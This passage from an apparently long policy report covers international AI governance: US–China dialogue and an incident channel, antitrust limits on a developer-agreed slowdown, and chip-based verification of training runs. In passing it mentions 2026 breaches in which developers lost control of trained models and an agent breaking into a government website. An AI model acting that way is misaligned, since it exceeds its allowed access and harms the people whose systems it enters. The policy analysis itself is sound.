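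Shipping has had this problem for decades, because an owner can register a ship in a country with which it has little other connection. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity. Countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their ports. Since 1982 European countries have shared the results and focused more on ships from registries with bad records. An AI regulator could similarly accept foreign audits in general but inspect a sample of the developers that rely on them.

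### Starting with the countries that host developers and chips

An agreement among the United States, China and the few other places essential to the chip supply could cover most frontier training without waiting for nearly 200 countries to agree. Trager and colleagues see a small group as a possible first step and think the prospect of one could encourage other countries to accept a broader agreement.

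Countries outside the group have good reasons to object. Their hospitals and government websites would remain exposed to the developers' mistakes, as Australia's were, but they would have no vote on the precautions. They might also suspect the members of using safety rules to hold back competitors. One compromise is to reserve some seats for the leading countries and others for everyone else. The IAEA, for example, guarantees board seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology.

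The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have so far agreed to talk. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

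The table compares their accounts of the September agreement and of the leaders' next meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen. It uses the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
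| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The term "super intelligence" | Xi seemed to like it, according to Trump | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |
| Shenzhen meeting | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The differences in wording matter little, except perhaps in the last row, where Bessent described a specific limit on military AI and the Chinese statement is so general that it commits Beijing to almost nothing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*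 (2026).

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but UDN reported that officials had set the next round of the dialogue for the 27th. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, still described the round as forthcoming. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

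The incident channel will be of little use until each government can find out what its own developers have done. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the job. The United States has no such federal requirement. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese government website, the US government might first hear about it from China, and would then have to persuade Chinese officials that it was an accident.

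Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed similar questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, including how quickly each side must report and what happens if it does not. It also quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could begin cooperating with China before the federal government does. There is a precedent in the non-binding climate agreement that California signed with China's planning agency in 2013. But the US Constitution requires states to get Congress's consent for binding agreements with foreign governments, so California can exchange ideas with China but probably cannot promise it access to incident reports.

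Few experts expect much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, VOA reports. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

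*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) argues that rivals can still cooperate on technical matters, citing the EU's trade and energy links with Russia. However, most of the EU's imports of Russian gas ended after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An incident channel between two rival governments might also fail in a serious crisis, when they would need it most.

### A slowdown agreed by developers

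Developers could act without waiting for governments. In his September essay, Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. Competition law is the first obstacle to such coordination.

The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly decided to delay their next models, a customer or prosecutor could argue that they had made such an agreement. A safety motive might not be a valid defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable.

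European competition law is also a risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. AI developers would say their case is different because they were holding back a technology that might cause harm, not one that would have reduced it. But the case shows that the Commission will treat an agreement to limit technical development as a cartel.

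Even a lawful agreement can attract an investigation if the government dislikes its purpose. In 2019 the US Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. The department closed the inquiry five months later without taking action.

Companies have options that carry less antitrust risk than agreeing with each other to slow down. Each can pause on its own, as OpenAI did in September, and they can share safety research or jointly ask for a law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also sponsor a voluntary agreement that gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust risk, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

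A voluntary pause can also be undermined by any developer that ignores it. If the leading companies stop for six months while a rival four months behind continues at its usual speed, the rival ends up two months ahead. It might gain less, because followers make some of their progress by imitating leaders, but the paused companies would still feel pressure to restart early. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July.

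A company could also break its promise secretly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eight weeks after pausing the training of its most capable models. It may have trained Astra before the pause, but outsiders could not independently check whether it had.

### Checking chips and data centres

Large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can start by looking for the hardware. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of advanced chips and their owners, with a unique number for each chip. They also cite a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would check the fingerprints from a sample of chips against the training the developer had declared, so hiding a large run would require hiding many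 chips.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Combining them would give inspectors the kind of backup Landau wanted for public agencies. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

The thresholds could also let an operator just below the limit for data centres train a model above the limit for models without needing its own licence. If each chip managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a data centre with 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The same data centre would take about eight years to reach California's 10^26, so inspectors could concentrate on much larger sites if they cared only about the biggest models. Smuggled chips would be harder to account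 for, because a new register would not show who already has them.

Such checks would do little to prevent a repeat of the 2026 breaches, in which developers lost control of models they had already trained. An inspector could have confirmed that OpenAI had stopped every training run without learning anything about what its agents were doing. Verifying that a developer tests its models safely would require access to the test environment and its logs, which companies and their home governments guard closely.

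### The case for looser arrangements

Regulators can do a good deal without any of these agreements. California and the European Commission both questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach without a treaty between them. They could already share what they learned, as far as their confidentiality rules allow. Either could also continue alone, whereas a certification system might not survive if the United States left.

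Aviation is a better example of this than ICAO's formal role suggests. Trager and colleagues, who interviewed a senior British aviation safety official, write that much of the improvement in safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together. When a Russian airliner crashed after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in 2015, Britain stopped its flights to and from the airport without needing a ruling from ICAO. Other countries could look at Britain's decision and make their own.

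Loose arrangements also let governments try different methods before they commit to one. China requires registration before a public launch, Illinois will require yearly audits, and Britain tests models by agreement. A treaty signed in 2026 would have had to choose among these with very little evidence about which works best. It might also have been hard to amend, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned.

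The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to help. With a shared list of government contacts, OpenAI's warning might have reached Australian ministers sooner, but the list would not have given Australian inspectors access to the company's test environment. A binding agreement would most benefit the countries with the least leverage, but they have the least to offer when negotiating one.

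Some of the disagreement is about timing. Trager and colleagues expect national regulators to come first, then to share information and bring their rules closer together before an international body certifies anyone. Supporters of looser arrangements could accept all of these early steps, but would object once members had to refuse trade with a country that had failed its inspection.
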